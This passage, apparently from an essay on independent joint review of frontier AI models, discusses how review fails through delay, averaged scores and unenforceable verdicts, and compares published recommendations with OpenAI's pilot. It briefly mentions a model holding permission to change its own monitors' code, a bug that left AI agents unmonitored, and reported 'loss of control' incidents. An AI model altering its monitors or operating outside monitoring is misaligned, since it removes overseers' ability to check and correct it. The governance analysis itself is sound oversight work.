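Joint review can also fail when someone benefits from leaving disagreements unresolved. Before a release, a critic may try to delay the decision by prolonging disputes. If the developer is already using the model internally, delay usually helps the developer. It can keep using the model while responding to each objection with a request for clarification, and it can cite the experts' disagreement as a reason to change nothing.

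This can mostly be fixed if everyone agrees in advance what happens when time runs out. By default, a model awaiting release could stay unreleased while a specific, well-supported objection is open, and a model already in use could lose the disputed permissions, such as the right to change the code of its own monitors. Delay would then disadvantage the developer, who bears the burden of proof and holds most of the information. New objections would still need a limit, or critics could use the same rule to block everything.

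Averaging the assessors' verdicts can also hide a disagreement, even one that depends on a single broken test. A board paper that gives a single score without listing the separate verdicts is a warning sign, and the board can fix this by asking for them.

### A verdict that nobody has to act on

The last way joint review can fail is that the developer releases the model even though the assessors found a serious fault and the adjudicators upheld it. No procedure the assessors run can prevent this.

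Developers sometimes act quickly on what outsiders find, but this is weak evidence about what a company would do if a panel told it to postpone a release worth billions of dollars. METR discovered a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities they found that affected its production safeguards. These repairs cost little compared with delaying a major model.

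The law requires little more. Illinois' SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. That is stronger than California's rule, which only requires disclosure, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether a particular model is safe enough. Lawsuits may deter carelessness, but they come after something has gone wrong, too late to decide whether to release a model. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

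A review is powerless if nobody can say, before it starts, which decision a negative verdict would change. A developer could bind itself by promising its board, or agreeing in a contract with a customer, not to release a model despite an upheld objection. These commitments are only as strong as the board's or the customer's willingness to enforce them. A regulator with the power to stop a release would be a stronger check, but it would need enough expertise to tell a fatal objection from a minor one.

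### What the proposed remedies cover

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed recommendations so far, and OpenAI's pilot meets some of them:

| Problem | Recommendation by Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as internal staff doing similar work, with specific reasons for any refusal | Apollo: agreed claims, models and periods. Transluce: selected models and evaluations, with the right to ask for more |
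| Redactions | A narrow right to remove sensitive information, with evaluators stating whether it affects their conclusions | Apollo and Transluce can both report the effect of redactions |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce |
| Unresolved concerns | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee |
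| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure, no significant commercial ties, and no payment tied to findings | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff |

Charnock and colleagues discuss one option that would weaken the rest, an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. They see that this might persuade more developers to take part, but they recommend guarantees that developers can't block findings, which seems the better choice. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and suppressed the four that went badly, readers would see six favourable reports and have to guess what the other four contained.

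Redactions need similar care, because an unmarked omission may mislead readers more than a marked one. METR kept control of its *Frontier Risk Report*, but the four companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Marking omissions would be especially valuable in a joint review, since a redaction might remove one assessor's reasons and leave the others' intact.

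*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four assurance levels, which range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Printing a level beside each verdict in a joint report would help the board see that one assessor had spent a week with documents and another had spent months inside the company. It would not show whether the two assessors had the same blind spot.

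These remedies mainly protect the relationship between one developer and one assessor, as do Apollo's rules on financial interests and Transluce's promise to report refused requests. Charnock and colleagues mention using several evaluation organisations, but to gather enough expertise, not to have them check one another. A panel could adopt every remedy in the table and still be unable to compare evidence if each member had signed a separate agreement with the developer. The panel would need one common agreement, signed before anyone sees the case, that lets the assessors share their findings with one another.
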